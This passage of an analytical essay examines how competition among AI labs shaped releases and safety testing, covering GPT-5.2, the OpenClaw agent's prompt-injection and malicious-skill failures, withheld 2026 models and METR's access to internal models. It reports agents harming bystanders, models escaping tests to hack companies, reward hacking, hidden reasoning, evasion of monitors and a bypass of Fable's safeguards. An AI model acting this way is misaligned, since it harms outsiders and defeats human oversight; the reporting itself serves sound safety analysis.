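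OpenAI delayed adult mode for a different reason. It was still working on a way to identify teenagers without misidentifying adults, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates ChatGPT after "Code Red" scramble* (2025). So even during the emergency, OpenAI held back a popular feature partly for safety. Mistaking teenagers for adults would have exposed children to sexual content, and the company already faced lawsuits over harm to users.

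### Did GPT-5.2 come out early?

In the week of the memo, Warren reported for The Verge (*OpenAI’s GPT-5.2 ‘code red’ response to Google is coming next week*) that OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.2 later in December, but was now aiming for December 9 because of pressure from competitors. It came out on December 11. The Wall Street Journal reported that executives had overruled some employees who wanted more time to improve the model.

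OpenAI gave a different account. Fidji Simo, who ran its products, told reporters that the code red had helped with the release but was "not the reason it is coming out this week in particular". *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind* (Kahn, 2025) adds that some business customers had been testing the model for several weeks, so it must have existed before the memo. Simo also denied that OpenAI had rushed the release, and executives said GPT-5.2 was not a response to Gemini 3.

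Both accounts could be largely true. A company with a finished model can launch earlier without building anything faster, and Warren wrote that GPT-5.2 was ready. The disagreement is about why OpenAI chose that week. The evidence that it moved the date up comes from anonymous sources, but two news organizations reported pressure on the schedule, and OpenAI had an obvious interest in not seeming hurried. OpenAI probably did move the release, though by less than three weeks, since the original date was also in December.

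OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7, GPT-5.1 on November 12 and GPT-5.2 on December 11. It works on several versions at once, so the 29 days between the last two releases are weak evidence of haste, though some observers also pointed to the short gap.

### What is known about its safety testing

OpenAI published a system card, a report on the model's safety tests, on the day it released GPT-5.2. The card describes the tests and their results, but not how long the tests took or whether the release date cut any of them short. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether moving the launch reduced OpenAI's safety effort. The employees who asked for a delay wanted to improve the model, which may or may not have included making it safer.

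The results themselves were mixed. GPT-5.2 came in two main versions, a fast one called Instant and a reasoning one called Thinking. These are some of the largest changes in OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025):

| Test | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Instant: acceptable answers in hard conversations about mental health | 88.3% | 99.5% |
| Instant: acceptable answers to hard requests involving hate | 89.7% | 80.2% |
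| Instant: acceptable answers when users try known tricks to get around its rules | 97.6% | 87.8% |
| Thinking: acceptable answers in hard conversations about mental health | 68.4% | 91.5% |
| Thinking: deceptive answers in ordinary use | 7.7% | 1.6% |
| Thinking: invented answers about an image that is missing | 34.3% | 88.8% |

GPT-5.2 improved a lot on mental health, the subject of several of the lawsuits, but its Instant version became easier to trick. OpenAI knew this when it released the model. It attributed part of the change to grading errors and the rest to a real decline in how the model handled some requests for illicit help, which it said it would investigate for future updates.

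That was not necessarily reckless. The same version resisted tricks slightly better than the GPT-5 model of two months earlier, and OpenAI had chosen the conversations because they were hard for its models. The missing-image result also overstates the problem, because some prompts required a bare answer, such as a whole number, so the model could not point out that the image was missing. With looser instructions, it invented an answer 54% of the time, still well above GPT-5.1's 34%.

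Two outside groups also tested the model. Irregular, a security company, measured its hacking skills, and Apollo Research looked for deception and sabotage. Apollo concluded that the model was unlikely to be able to cause a catastrophe by scheming against its developers. OpenAI clearly ran its usual tests, but nobody can check whether another two weeks would have let it fix the faults those tests found.

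### Training the model to win comparisons

Altman's memo had another consequence for safety. His first priority was to improve the model through "better use of user signals", and he wrote that OpenAI should be at the top of LM Arena. ChatGPT sometimes shows users two answers and prompts them to pick the better one. OpenAI gathers millions of these choices a day and can train a model to produce the kind of answer people pick.

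OpenAI had relied heavily on this method for GPT-4o, its main chatbot model from May 2024. According to the Journal report in Low, early versions trained this way hardly improved on internal tests of science and reasoning, but they did far better than expected on LM Arena and increased the number of daily ChatGPT users. Some staff had warned that overusing the signals could make the model unsafe.

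In the spring of 2025, GPT-4o became known for sycophancy, or telling people what they wanted to hear. Some users became delusional during long conversations with it, and families sued. Some doctors and mental health experts say chatbots may trigger or worsen such problems in vulnerable people, while OpenAI and others say it isn't clear how much AI causes them. OpenAI says it has since limited the influence of user feedback and balances it with expert review. GPT-5.2's mental health scores suggest this had some effect.

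In the worked example of months of testing, competition changes only the release date, so the example leaves out this kind of harm. Competition can also change what a lab trains its model to do. If people choose a chatbot after comparing a few answers, a lab gains by making those answers appealing, even if answering that way does damage over months of use. More testing helps only if somebody tests for that damage, which is hard to find in a short trial.

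### How easily users switch

Google opened its chatbot to the public 111 days after ChatGPT came out. In 2025, OpenAI released o3-mini 11 days after DeepSeek's R1, and GPT-5.2 23 days after Google's Gemini 3. By then the large labs usually already had another model nearly ready, so a rival's launch could change that model's price or release date within weeks.

After ChatGPT had shown how many people wanted a chatbot, DeepSeek and Gemini showed that many of them would try another one. But trying an app is much less of a commitment than switching to it, and the 23 million newcomers to Gemini may well have kept ChatGPT on their phones. App charts also rank recent downloads, which puts an app that most people already have at a disadvantage.

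The web traffic figures from that autumn are ambiguous too. Similarweb's data, which Kahn and colleagues cite, show that visits to Gemini rose 14.3% in November to 1.35 billion, while visits to ChatGPT fell from about 6 billion to 5.84 billion. But November is a day shorter than October, so if October's total was close to 6 billion, ChatGPT's daily visits hardly changed.

Waiting costs a lab the most when users leave easily and don't come back. Suppose a lab has 800 million users, each worth $1 a month, and loses 2% of them for each month that a rival's product is better. A one-month delay drives away 16 million people. If they return as soon as the lab catches up, the lab loses about $16 million at most. If they stay away for three years, it loses $576 million.

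Altman seems to expect something like this. PC Gamer's *Sam Altman says Google is 'still a huge threat'* reports that he called personalization "extremely sticky" in an interview with the journalist Alex Kantrowitz, and said people often stay with ChatGPT after one "magical experience". The same would apply to people who had one with Gemini. He compared competitive threats to pandemics, where acting early matters most, and expected to declare a code red once or twice a year for a long time. About two weeks after the memo, he said Gemini 3 had so far done less damage than OpenAI had feared.

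ChatGPT and Gemini both grew during 2025. Kantrowitz put ChatGPT at around 400 million weekly users early in the year and 800 million by December, when Google's latest figure for Gemini was 650 million monthly users. Someone who opens an app once a month counts toward Google's monthly figure but usually not toward OpenAI's weekly one, so ChatGPT's lead was larger than the difference between the two figures.

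OpenAI was in a weaker position with business customers. At the end of 2025, the investment firm Menlo Ventures put OpenAI's share of that market at 27%, against 40% for Anthropic and 21% for Google. OpenAI disputed the figures, and Menlo invests in Anthropic. But OpenAI later planned to shift its focus from consumers to coding tools and businesses because of Anthropic's success there, according to CTech's *Code red*.

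## OpenClaw, an agent built on other companies' models

Every launch described so far came from a company, but OpenClaw began as a weekend project by Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer who had spent 13 years building a PDF software business. It is an AI agent, a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks as well as answer questions. Steinberger connected other companies' models to his chat apps and computer instead of training his own, and he gave the code away.

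He published the first version in November 2025 as WhatsApp Relay and later renamed it Clawdbot, a pun on Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic's lawyers asked him to reconsider the name, so he changed it to Moltbot on January 27, 2026, and to OpenClaw three days later. OpenAI had hired him by mid-February.

### How the agent works

The user installs a program called the gateway on a laptop or a rented server, connects it to a language model, and writes to the agent from WhatsApp, Telegram or another chat app. According to *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026), the gateway then sends the model the chat history, the available add-ons and a list of the tools the agent may use. The model can answer with text or with an instruction to use a tool, for example to open a file, run a command or send an email. The gateway carries out the instruction and passes the result back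 to the model, which chooses the next step.

The agent keeps running while its owner is away and remembers earlier conversations. In one of OpenClaw's own examples, a parent asks it once to watch their inbox for emails from their children's school, and it sends a Telegram message when homework is due.

OpenClaw can also extend itself by changing its own code or installing add-ons called skills. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) treats this as the main difference from earlier agents. A skill is mostly a page of written instructions for a task, and people share skills on a public site called ClawHub.

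### What the labs already had

The labs' models could already do all of this, since OpenClaw used them unchanged. OpenAI also had Codex, an agent for programmers, but it had put its planned agents for shopping and health on hold after the "code red" of December 2025, about eight weeks before OpenClaw took off. Binns (2026), in *OpenClaw and Moltbook*, argued that OpenClaw only felt new. UNU's *The Lobster in the Machine* also found no single feature remarkable, but said it mattered that an agent was now in use outside laboratories and demos.

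OpenAI's other priorities explain some of the delay, and safety probably explains more. A language model receives its owner's requests and the material it is working on as one stream of text, so it can follow commands hidden in an email or web page. This attack is called prompt injection, and OpenClaw's announcement of its final name described it as an unsolved, industry-wide problem. It is more dangerous in an agent, which can send its owner's files to a stranger, than in a chatbot, where the result is a bad answer.

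By default, OpenClaw runs commands on its owner's computer without asking for approval. OpenClaw's *Security trust model* describes this as intentional. A company with hundreds of millions of users would have found that default hard to defend. Steinberger wrote on his website, steipete.me, that an agent his mother could use would need "a lot more thought on how to do it safely".

Steinberger had no existing product that an agent would hurt and no corporate reputation to protect, so the concerns that held Google back in 2022 didn't apply to him.

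### How far it spread

A post on the technology site Hacker News drew attention to the project in late January, according to *Agents Unleashed*. Interest grew with Moltbook, a forum where agents were supposed to do all the posting. On January 30 Steinberger reported 2 million visitors in a week and more than 100,000 stars on GitHub, the site that hosts the code. By May the project had over 360,000 stars, the sixth most on GitHub.

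Star counts don't show how many people used OpenClaw, since adding a star takes only a click. Nobody knows the number of users, because each copy ran on its owner's machine. Security companies could count only the copies visible from the internet. Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* found that these had risen from about 1,000 to 21,639 by January 31, in less than a week. The count had passed 135,000 by February 12, according to *135,000+ OpenClaw AI agents exposed online as misconfiguration fuels takeover risk* (Constantinescu, 2026).

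Later counts of visible OpenClaw machines conflict. *ASTELD* (2026) cites live checks in late March that found about 500,000, while longform.social, a weaker source, gives a Censys count of 63,070 for March 31. The larger figure may include machines that only resembled OpenClaw in a quick search, so a safer estimate is tens of thousands, perhaps many more.

ClawHub's growth is better documented. It listed 2,857 skills around the start of February. *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) counted 33,399 on March 20 and 65,175 in late June. By then, people were adding new skills at a fraction of the March rate.

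These numbers mostly reflect enthusiasm among people with technical skills. In *Moltbook is the most interesting place on the internet right now*, Willison (2026) was struck by how many people adopted OpenClaw despite the trouble of setting it up. Demand for OpenClaw was strong but narrower than demand for ChatGPT, which anyone could try in a minute.

### The security failures

Many owners left their agents where strangers could reach them. OpenClaw's control page is normally meant to be opened only from the computer it runs on. MITRE (2026), a nonprofit research organization, reports that in January a researcher found hundreds of these pages on the public internet and could read stored passwords and give the agents orders. Most of the copies that Censys found required an access token, but SecurityScorecard's *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface* rated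 35.4% of the copies it observed as vulnerable to an outsider running commands on them.

SecurityScorecard blamed the default settings, which it said opened OpenClaw to the whole internet, but Censys reported that OpenClaw accepted only local connections by default. Both could be right, because according to OpenClaw's *Security* page, ordinary installations accept only local connections, while the prepackaged versions called containers also accept outside ones.

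An OpenClaw update on January 29 fixed several serious flaws, but Techzine reported that most of the exposed copies were still running older versions. Each owner had to install the update, whereas Microsoft had been able to limit Bing's conversations for everyone at once.

The second problem was malicious skills. According to *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026), anyone with an account more than a week old could publish a skill. Koi Security checked all 2,857 skills on ClawHub and found that 341, about one in eight, were malicious. Of those, 335 seemed to come from a single campaign. SC Media's *OpenClaw agents targeted with 341 malicious ClawHub skills* reports that many posed as cryptocurrency or YouTube tools and led people to install software that stole passwords. Within days, other researchers had traced at least 1,184 malicious skills to twelve accounts.

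Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, points out that a malicious skill, once installed, can do everything the agent can do. It therefore doesn't have to break into anything.

ClawHub's three automated scanners were not a reliable defense. Xiong and Zhang found that they disagreed on 38% of the skills all three checked. Two security specialists reviewed 180 skills by hand. The best scanner caught about 61% of those the specialists thought needed a closer look, and the worst caught 22%. The sample came from a pool of only 276 skills, so these rates may not hold for the whole site.

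Researchers at the company HiddenLayer demonstrated that prompt injection through a web page could make the agent run commands and save new instructions for itself, which let an attacker keep control afterward. MITRE found that OpenClaw stored its memories without distinguishing what its owner had told it from what it had read on a website.

*Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email* (Akhond, Khatun and Uddin, 2026) examines 342 public reports of security problems with OpenClaw. It concludes that the problems came mainly from weak boundaries between what the agent reads and what it can do, and were not isolated bugs. The study did not check whether an attacker could exploit each one.

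Some harm occurred without an attacker. In February, as Willison (2026) recounts, a volunteer who maintains a widely used programming library rejected a contribution from an agent that seemed to be running on OpenClaw, and the agent published a blog post accusing him of prejudice. In August, an agent trying to get its user into a gym class discovered that the booking site let anyone cancel other people's reservations. It tested this on the person at the top of the waitlist, then told its user that he had moved up a place.

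In January, Willison had picked OpenClaw as the project most likely to cause a "Challenger disaster", a reference to the space shuttle lost in 1986. These incidents are far smaller, but the people harmed had not agreed to take part.

### What the large companies did next

OpenAI first responded by hiring Steinberger. *OpenAI hires OpenClaw AI agent developer Peter Steinberg* (Mijares Torres, 2026) reports that Altman announced the hire on February 15 and said OpenClaw would continue as an open-source project in a foundation that OpenAI would support. Steinberger had spent the previous week talking to the major labs. He wrote that he didn't want to build another large company and that joining OpenAI was the fastest way to bring agents to everyone.

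OpenAI gained his expertise but couldn't secure OpenClaw's lead for itself, because anyone may copy the code, as Chinese companies quickly did. Tencent and Z.ai had announced services based on OpenClaw by March, and other Chinese developers adapted it to work with DeepSeek's models and Chinese messaging apps. In March, the Chinese government also restricted the use of OpenClaw at state agencies and banks, while several local governments offered to support businesses that built on it.

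Microsoft changed its position too. Nadella compared OpenClaw to a virus in February, and by May his company was testing ClawPilot, a product based on it.

American companies released more consumer agents in the late summer and autumn. ClawBeat's *The tech battle to build your AI assistant* (2026), an automated summary of an Axios article, lists Meta's Muse, SpaceXAI's Grok Bot, a startup product called Instinct and an overhauled Siri from Apple. At the end of September, OpenAI introduced Dots, agents that run all the time and offer help without being asked, according to ClawBeat's *The Battle to Be Your Personal AI Agent Is Here* (2026), which summarizes a WIRED article.

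OpenClaw can't have caused all of these:

| Product | Earlier plans or products | OpenClaw's likely influence |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese versions of OpenClaw, Microsoft's ClawPilot | None needed, since they reuse OpenClaw's code | Decisive |
| OpenAI's Dots | Personal agents that OpenAI postponed in December 2025 | Considerable, since OpenAI hired Steinberger to work on personal agents |
| OpenAI's ChatGPT Work (August) | Codex, which it adapts for office work | Probably small |
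| Apple's new Siri | Apple had promised a more capable Siri in 2024 | Probably small |
| Muse, Grok Bot, Instinct | Unclear | Suggested only by the timing |

OpenAI took more than seven months to go from hiring Steinberger to announcing Dots. It had answered DeepSeek in 11 days with a model that was already nearly finished. A safe personal agent evidently took more work, and the market was less certain. ClawBeat's *OpenAI is building AI agents for everything. Will everyone use them?* (2026), a summary of a TechCrunch article, gives internal figures showing that 98% of OpenAI's employees used Codex but less than 1% of its individual subscribers did. OpenAI's staff already knew what agents could do, but they learned from OpenClaw that outsiders wanted one badly enough to put up with a difficult installation.

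### What model providers could require

If the leading labs had agreed in 2025 to hold back personal agents until they could prevent prompt injection, the agreement would not have bound Steinberger. To build OpenClaw, he needed only the access to their models that any programmer could buy.

The labs have some control over outsiders through the terms on which they sell that access. A provider could forbid agents that run commands without approval, or require developers to isolate an agent from the rest of the computer. It could also screen for hidden instructions, because the emails and web pages an agent reads pass through the provider's model. But it can't see whether an owner has left the control page open to the internet, and it would often have to trust what developers say about approval and isolation.

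Users can also easily escape strict terms. OpenClaw works with models from many companies, and version 2.0, released on August 30, can use any ChatGPT or Claude subscription, access key or local model already on a computer. If one lab cut OpenClaw off, users could switch the same day to a competitor or to an open-weight model that no company can withdraw. OpenClaw advises people to use strong models as a precaution against prompt injection, so a ban by the most careful lab could send users to models that are easier to trick.

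There is a good case for leaving such experiments unrestricted. Because OpenClaw's code was public, outsiders found many of its faults within weeks, and other developers could learn from them. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* notes that companies often base their own agents on open projects like this one. OpenClaw also gives people an assistant that doesn't tie them to one company. Its first users were mostly people who could judge the risk, and one of its maintainers warned that it was "far too dangerous" for anyone who couldn't use a command line.

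That last argument gets weaker as OpenClaw becomes easier to install, which was a main aim of version 2.0. The Register found that the new version still didn't isolate untrusted code by default. Providers could reasonably insist that any agent meant for beginners have safer defaults, such as isolating untrusted code and asking for approval before running risky commands. Experts could still switch these off, but most beginners never change the settings.

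## Models held back from the public in 2026

Anyone could install OpenClaw, but Anthropic and OpenAI withheld some of their strongest 2026 models from the public or limited them to selected users. Anthropic had also held back the first Claude in 2022. The 2026 cases are better documented because the US government intervened twice and outsiders tested some of the labs' internal models.

The Claude models and Model 2 are Anthropic's, and the GPT models are OpenAI's:

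| Model | Who limited it | Dates | Who had access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | From April 7, with no general release planned | More than 50 selected organizations |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic, then also the US government | From June 9 | Selected organizations, but no customers for two weeks in June |
| Claude Fable 5 | US government, by order | June 12 to July 1 | No customers |
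| GPT-5.6 | OpenAI, at the government's request | June 26 to July 9 | About 20 companies |
| Model 2 | Anthropic | No release planned as of August | Anthropic's staff |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | Delayed in August, released September 3 | The public, except for its strongest hacking abilities |

### Why Anthropic held back Mythos

The public first learned of Mythos from a leak that Fortune reported in March. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), the leaked material described a model "larger and more intelligent" than Opus, Anthropic's best public models at the time.

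Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7. In a few weeks of testing, the model had found thousands of security flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes one in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that had gone unnoticed for 27 years. Mythos could also write code to exploit such flaws, so a public release could have helped attackers before developers had fixed the flaws.

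Anthropic instead gave eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, access to the model so that they could repair important software. It also gave access to more than 40 other organizations and offered up to $100 million in free use. Google and Microsoft compete with Anthropic, so at least two rivals could try the model.

From the start, Anthropic said it wanted to offer models of this class to everyone once it could block their most dangerous output. It did so nine weeks later by releasing one model under two names. Selected users got Mythos 5, which had some safeguards removed, and the public got Fable 5. According to Anthropic's launch post, separate AI systems called classifiers check requests to Fable. If a request concerns hacking, biology or chemistry, or looks like an attempt to copy the model's abilities, an older and weaker model answers instead. This happened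 in fewer than 5% of sessions.

In the month before the launch, Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on the cybersecurity safeguards by moving people from other teams. It also let the classifiers block many harmless requests, a tradeoff it said it made to release Fable "both safely and quickly". In the worked example of months of testing, a lab can launch sooner only by accepting more risk, but Anthropic could also launch sooner by making the product less useful.

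### The order to cut off Fable

Three days after the launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national, including its own foreign employees, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order was a binding export control that took effect immediately. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for all customers.

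The concern arose after Amazon researchers found a way around Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code that exploited one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same flaws, and that every model tested could write the same exploit. If that is right, the government withdrew Fable over something people could already do with other products.

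Those tests are Anthropic's own, and the government's side is harder to assess. According to Fortune (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had spent two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests, but that doesn't explain what they thought was dangerous.

Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon researchers' method more than 99% of the time, though it also interrupts ordinary programming more often. Users got Fable back after 19 days.

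### GPT-5.6 and Astra

The next model held back was OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Schwartz, Palazzolo and Efrati reported in *Trump Administration Asks OpenAI to Stagger Release of New Model* that officials had raised security concerns about it. OpenAI had been showing the model to the government for about a month and thought it might have to stagger the release, but Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) notes that the company did not expect to need officials' approval for each customer. The wider release came about two weeks later, on Thursday, July 9, according to Holmberg's *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (2026).

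In August OpenAI voluntarily slowed the release of its next model, Astra, because it could not rule out that the model had critical hacking abilities, the most serious level in its safety rules. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) called this a reversal of roles, because Anthropic, usually the more cautious company in public, had just said its most capable models didn't require a pause if it followed the safeguards in its new risk report.

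On September 1, OpenAI announced that Astra had reached the critical level, as the company had feared when it delayed the model, but that it would release it anyway. Only trusted testers would get Astra's strongest hacking abilities at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). The public got the rest of the model two days later. Anthropic had similarly restricted part of Fable.

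Anthropic's risk report also disclosed Model 2, which it used heavily for programming and generating data. The company told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory models it doesn't intend to release (*Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). So labs don't consider every unreleased model too dangerous to release. Some are experiments, and others may cost too much to run for millions of people.

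### What outsiders could learn

In February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do on their own, unusually close access to their most capable internal models, along with private information about how the companies used them. METR published its first Frontier Risk Report, based on this access, in May.

According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), AI agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without any human's knowledge or permission. They could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it running if the company made a serious effort to shut it down. METR expected sturdier rogue deployments to become much more plausible within months.

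A METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misbehaving model, and disabled or fooled the company's monitoring software with modest effort. But nobody was monitoring the researcher's notes. Monitors that could read them would have caught the researcher almost immediately, so METR concluded that the models of the time would find it very hard to do the same.

The exercise shows that a lab can inform outsiders about a model without launching it or revealing to rivals how many people would pay for it. METR considers regular assessments of a whole company more promising for this kind of risk than the usual assessments of each model when it goes public.

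However, these findings were soon out of date. METR had found that the best models still needed to reason in words on hard tasks, so monitoring that reasoning was likely to work as a safeguard. By September, Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) described Astra as better than its predecessors at avoiding monitoring. METR ran a second exercise from August to October, listed in *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*.

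METR also depends on the companies for access. Without it, outsiders have to rely on the evidence a lab chooses to publish, which can be weak. In a separate review, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's assessment of the risks from AI that automates research did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because of problems with the size and wording of a survey about how people used the model.

### The warnings from staff in November

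The argument over unreleased models became public on November 24. In the Axios article *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) wrote that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. She cited more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates. Some wanted to keep future models for internal use, while others wanted the companies to stop training new ones.

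They worried about two technical problems. Labs train models by rewarding them for passing tests, and more capable models are better at cheating to earn the reward, which can include bypassing safeguards. The most advanced models had also sometimes hidden their reasoning from the people checking it, or given them a misleading version.

The sources are anonymous, and "many" could mean a small share of two large workforces. Insiders also disagree about whether the problems can be fixed. The sources don't seem to be promoting their companies, although a company might benefit from a rumor that its technology is frighteningly powerful. Some accused executives of being out of touch and feared that those executives would put profits first.

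The replies that Mills quotes don't dispute the account. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and added that the company might hold back even when doing so was costly.

By then the public had other evidence of what the unreleased models could do. An Anthropic mathematician had used one to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, and another model had helped OpenAI produce proofs for hundreds of math problems. Although such results are strong evidence of a model's ability, they give almost no indication of what else it might do.

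### What holding back does not prevent

Withholding a model from the public keeps outsiders from using it in attacks, but the model can still cause harm during the company's own work. Labs sometimes run internal models with fewer protections than public ones. In July, OpenAI models escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Gioino (2026) reports in *'We can't trust them completely'* that OpenAI had deliberately left its safeguards off for the test. Anthropic's models also hacked three companies during tests that lacked the monitoring the company applies to its public products.

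Labs test this way because they can't measure a model's full hacking ability while a classifier is blocking it. But the victims were outside the labs and had not agreed to take part.

A withheld model can also speed up work on its successor. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, estimated from this that coding agents alone had more than doubled what an Anthropic researcher gets done. He assumed the code was as good as before, and some of his colleagues disagree with the estimate. It also covers models that anyone can buy, not only withheld ones.

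Even a much smaller effect would matter. Suppose a withheld model makes research 20% faster than the best public model does. A lab that keeps the model to itself for six months will make as much progress in that time as it would have made in 7.2 months with the public one. If it then withholds the next model too, its lead over everyone who relies on public models will keep growing.

Staff can also use far more computing power than customers can. In *AI*, a commentary on the Axios report, Parekh (2026) notes that a research run at Anthropic produced 31 million tokens in about 36 hours. He estimates that someone using the most expensive consumer plan to its limit would get about 3 million in the same time. So even if a lab released all its models, most people would see less of what those models can do than the staff see.

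Anthropic's staff had Mythos for at least six weeks before its announcement, according to Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*. The public got a model of similar ability nine weeks after the announcement. The gap between staff and public access was at least fifteen weeks, about as long as a leading lab typically takes to improve on its own best scores.

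### OpenAI's case for gradual release

OpenAI has long favored what it calls iterative deployment, releasing each improvement as it comes so that people can adapt and the company can learn from real use. If a lab instead holds back three versions and releases the fourth, the public and its competitors have to adjust to four improvements at once.

OpenAI restated part of this argument when it accepted the limits on GPT-5.6. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), the company said that government approval of customers should not become normal, because it keeps the best tools from people who need them, including those who defend computer systems. It also noted that tests can't anticipate every way people will use a model, so it presented the preview as a chance to find out whether the safeguards stopped misuse without getting in the way of ordinary work.

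Whether to hold a model back depends largely on whether it helps defenders more than attackers. OpenAI said that GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest version, was better at finding and fixing flaws than at carrying out complete attacks. In tests on two web browsers, it found bugs and some of the building blocks of an attack but did not produce a working attack by itself. Mythos Preview did, so a company could reasonably hold it back while releasing GPT-5.6 Sol widely.

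Anthropic's handling of Mythos suggests that a lab can learn from real use without a public release, because more than 50 organizations can find a lot of faults. Giving the model to defenders first also lets them repair their software before attackers get the same tool. That head start matters because withdrawing a model, as Meta did with Galactica after it gave bad answers, can't undo a break-in.

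But a limited release has drawbacks too. The selected organizations were mostly large companies and maintainers of widely used software, so a small hospital running old software was unlikely to be among them. Anthropic has since tried to widen access, and in October it opened three access levels to security professionals who apply.

Another reply is that every gradual release is also a launch. OpenAI released ChatGPT partly to get public feedback, and Google responded to the release by reorganizing its product plans. When releases are small and frequent, competitors have more occasions to react, even though the public has less to absorb each time.

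OpenAI's own record may be the strongest objection to its argument. Gradual release prevents surprises only if a lab releases most of what it has, and Mills reports that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. In practice, both now take much the same approach, releasing a restricted version to the public, giving selected users more, and keeping their strongest models for themselves.

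### Does announcing a withheld model start a race?

Anthropic's announcement of Mythos showed what the company could build but revealed very little about how many people would pay for it. Most early use was free, so even the partners' enthusiasm was weak evidence of demand. The announcement could not have had the effect described in the worked example, where testing collapsed because a launch showed that the market was large.

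The withheld model could still have worried rivals, who learned that Anthropic might release a very strong model whenever it chose. But Anthropic publicly said it would wait until it had better safeguards. The firms in Fudenberg and Tirole's preemption game cannot commit to waiting, which is one reason they rush. Anthropic's statement was only a partial substitute for a binding commitment, because nobody could enforce it and the company alone decided when the safeguards were good enough. A rival that expected a long wait would have been surprised when it ended nine weeks later.

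OpenAI's behavior suggests that Anthropic's announcement of Mythos on April 7 did not start the race. *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (Axios, 2026) reports that OpenAI was already finishing a similar model that day and planned to give it to a small group of companies through an existing program. A lab can't build such a model in the few weeks between the March leak and the announcement. OpenAI had also begun showing GPT-5.6 to the government before Fable came out, so Fable's launch can't have prompted that model either.

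The announcement of Mythos Preview gave OpenAI a rival model to compare its own against. In June, OpenAI advertised that GPT-5.6 Sol was competitive with Mythos Preview on a hacking test while producing about a third as much text. Most people who read that comparison had never had access to Mythos. Labs can evidently compete for reputation with models they don't sell, and that may attract investors and researchers even when it brings in no customers.

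Public caution may also spread. Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, lists several Chinese companies that became more careful in the autumn. Moonshot reduced the hacking abilities of its latest model, Z.ai carried out security reviews before releasing a model's weights in stages, and Alibaba kept the stronger version of its newest model closed. She attributes the change partly to the debate abroad and partly to pressure within China. Alibaba also has a commercial reason to keep the model closed, since competitors can't run it themselves without the weights.

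## What competition does to safety testing

A lab that delays a release for more testing risks losing customers to less careful rivals, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Labs seldom publish how long their tests took, so it is hard to tell whether they have tested less under pressure. The evidence consists of a few leaks (mostly from OpenAI), the labs' own safety policies, several mathematical models, and an experiment in which members of the public played rival companies.

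### GPT-4o's week of tests

OpenAI launched GPT-4o, a model that works with speech and images as well as text, on May 13, 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. The arguments over Bard and Bing in 2023 had mostly been about whether a chatbot was fit to release, but staff complaints about GPT-4o were about how little time they had to test it.

The model was the first big test of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for checking whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe, such as a biological attack. According to a Washington Post investigation reprinted in the Sun Journal, the testing team fitted the tests into one week. Three people familiar with the matter said some safety staff felt pressured to meet a launch date OpenAI's leaders had set. The company had sent invitations to a launch party before testing began.

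A member of the preparedness team told the Post that the timing had been "squeezed" but that a week was enough to complete the tests. OpenAI's spokesperson said the company "didn't cut corners" but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful and said OpenAI would allow more time in future.

OpenAI did not obviously reduce its safety effort, if that effort includes staff and money as well as time. The team held rehearsals in the weeks before it received the model, and it spent hundreds of thousands of dollars to have human evaluators in several cities ready to start immediately. Despite this preparation, the team had to warn the Safety Advisory Group, which reviews a scorecard of risks and advises OpenAI's leaders, that the group would have little time to think about the results.

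In April, the team had also agreed with the leadership that if the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that it had already tested. This was a sensible precaution, because it is easier to act on a bad result when that means launching a somewhat weaker model instead of calling off the launch. It also shows how firmly OpenAI was holding to the date.

Nobody quoted in the article linked the date to Google's conference. The timing makes a link plausible, but the evidence that a deadline rushed the tests is much stronger than the evidence that a rival caused the deadline. There is no sign that the rushed week of testing let a catastrophic fault through. Staff had expected the model to pass, and its best-known fault, the sycophancy of 2025, was not the kind of danger these tests covered.

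### From months to days

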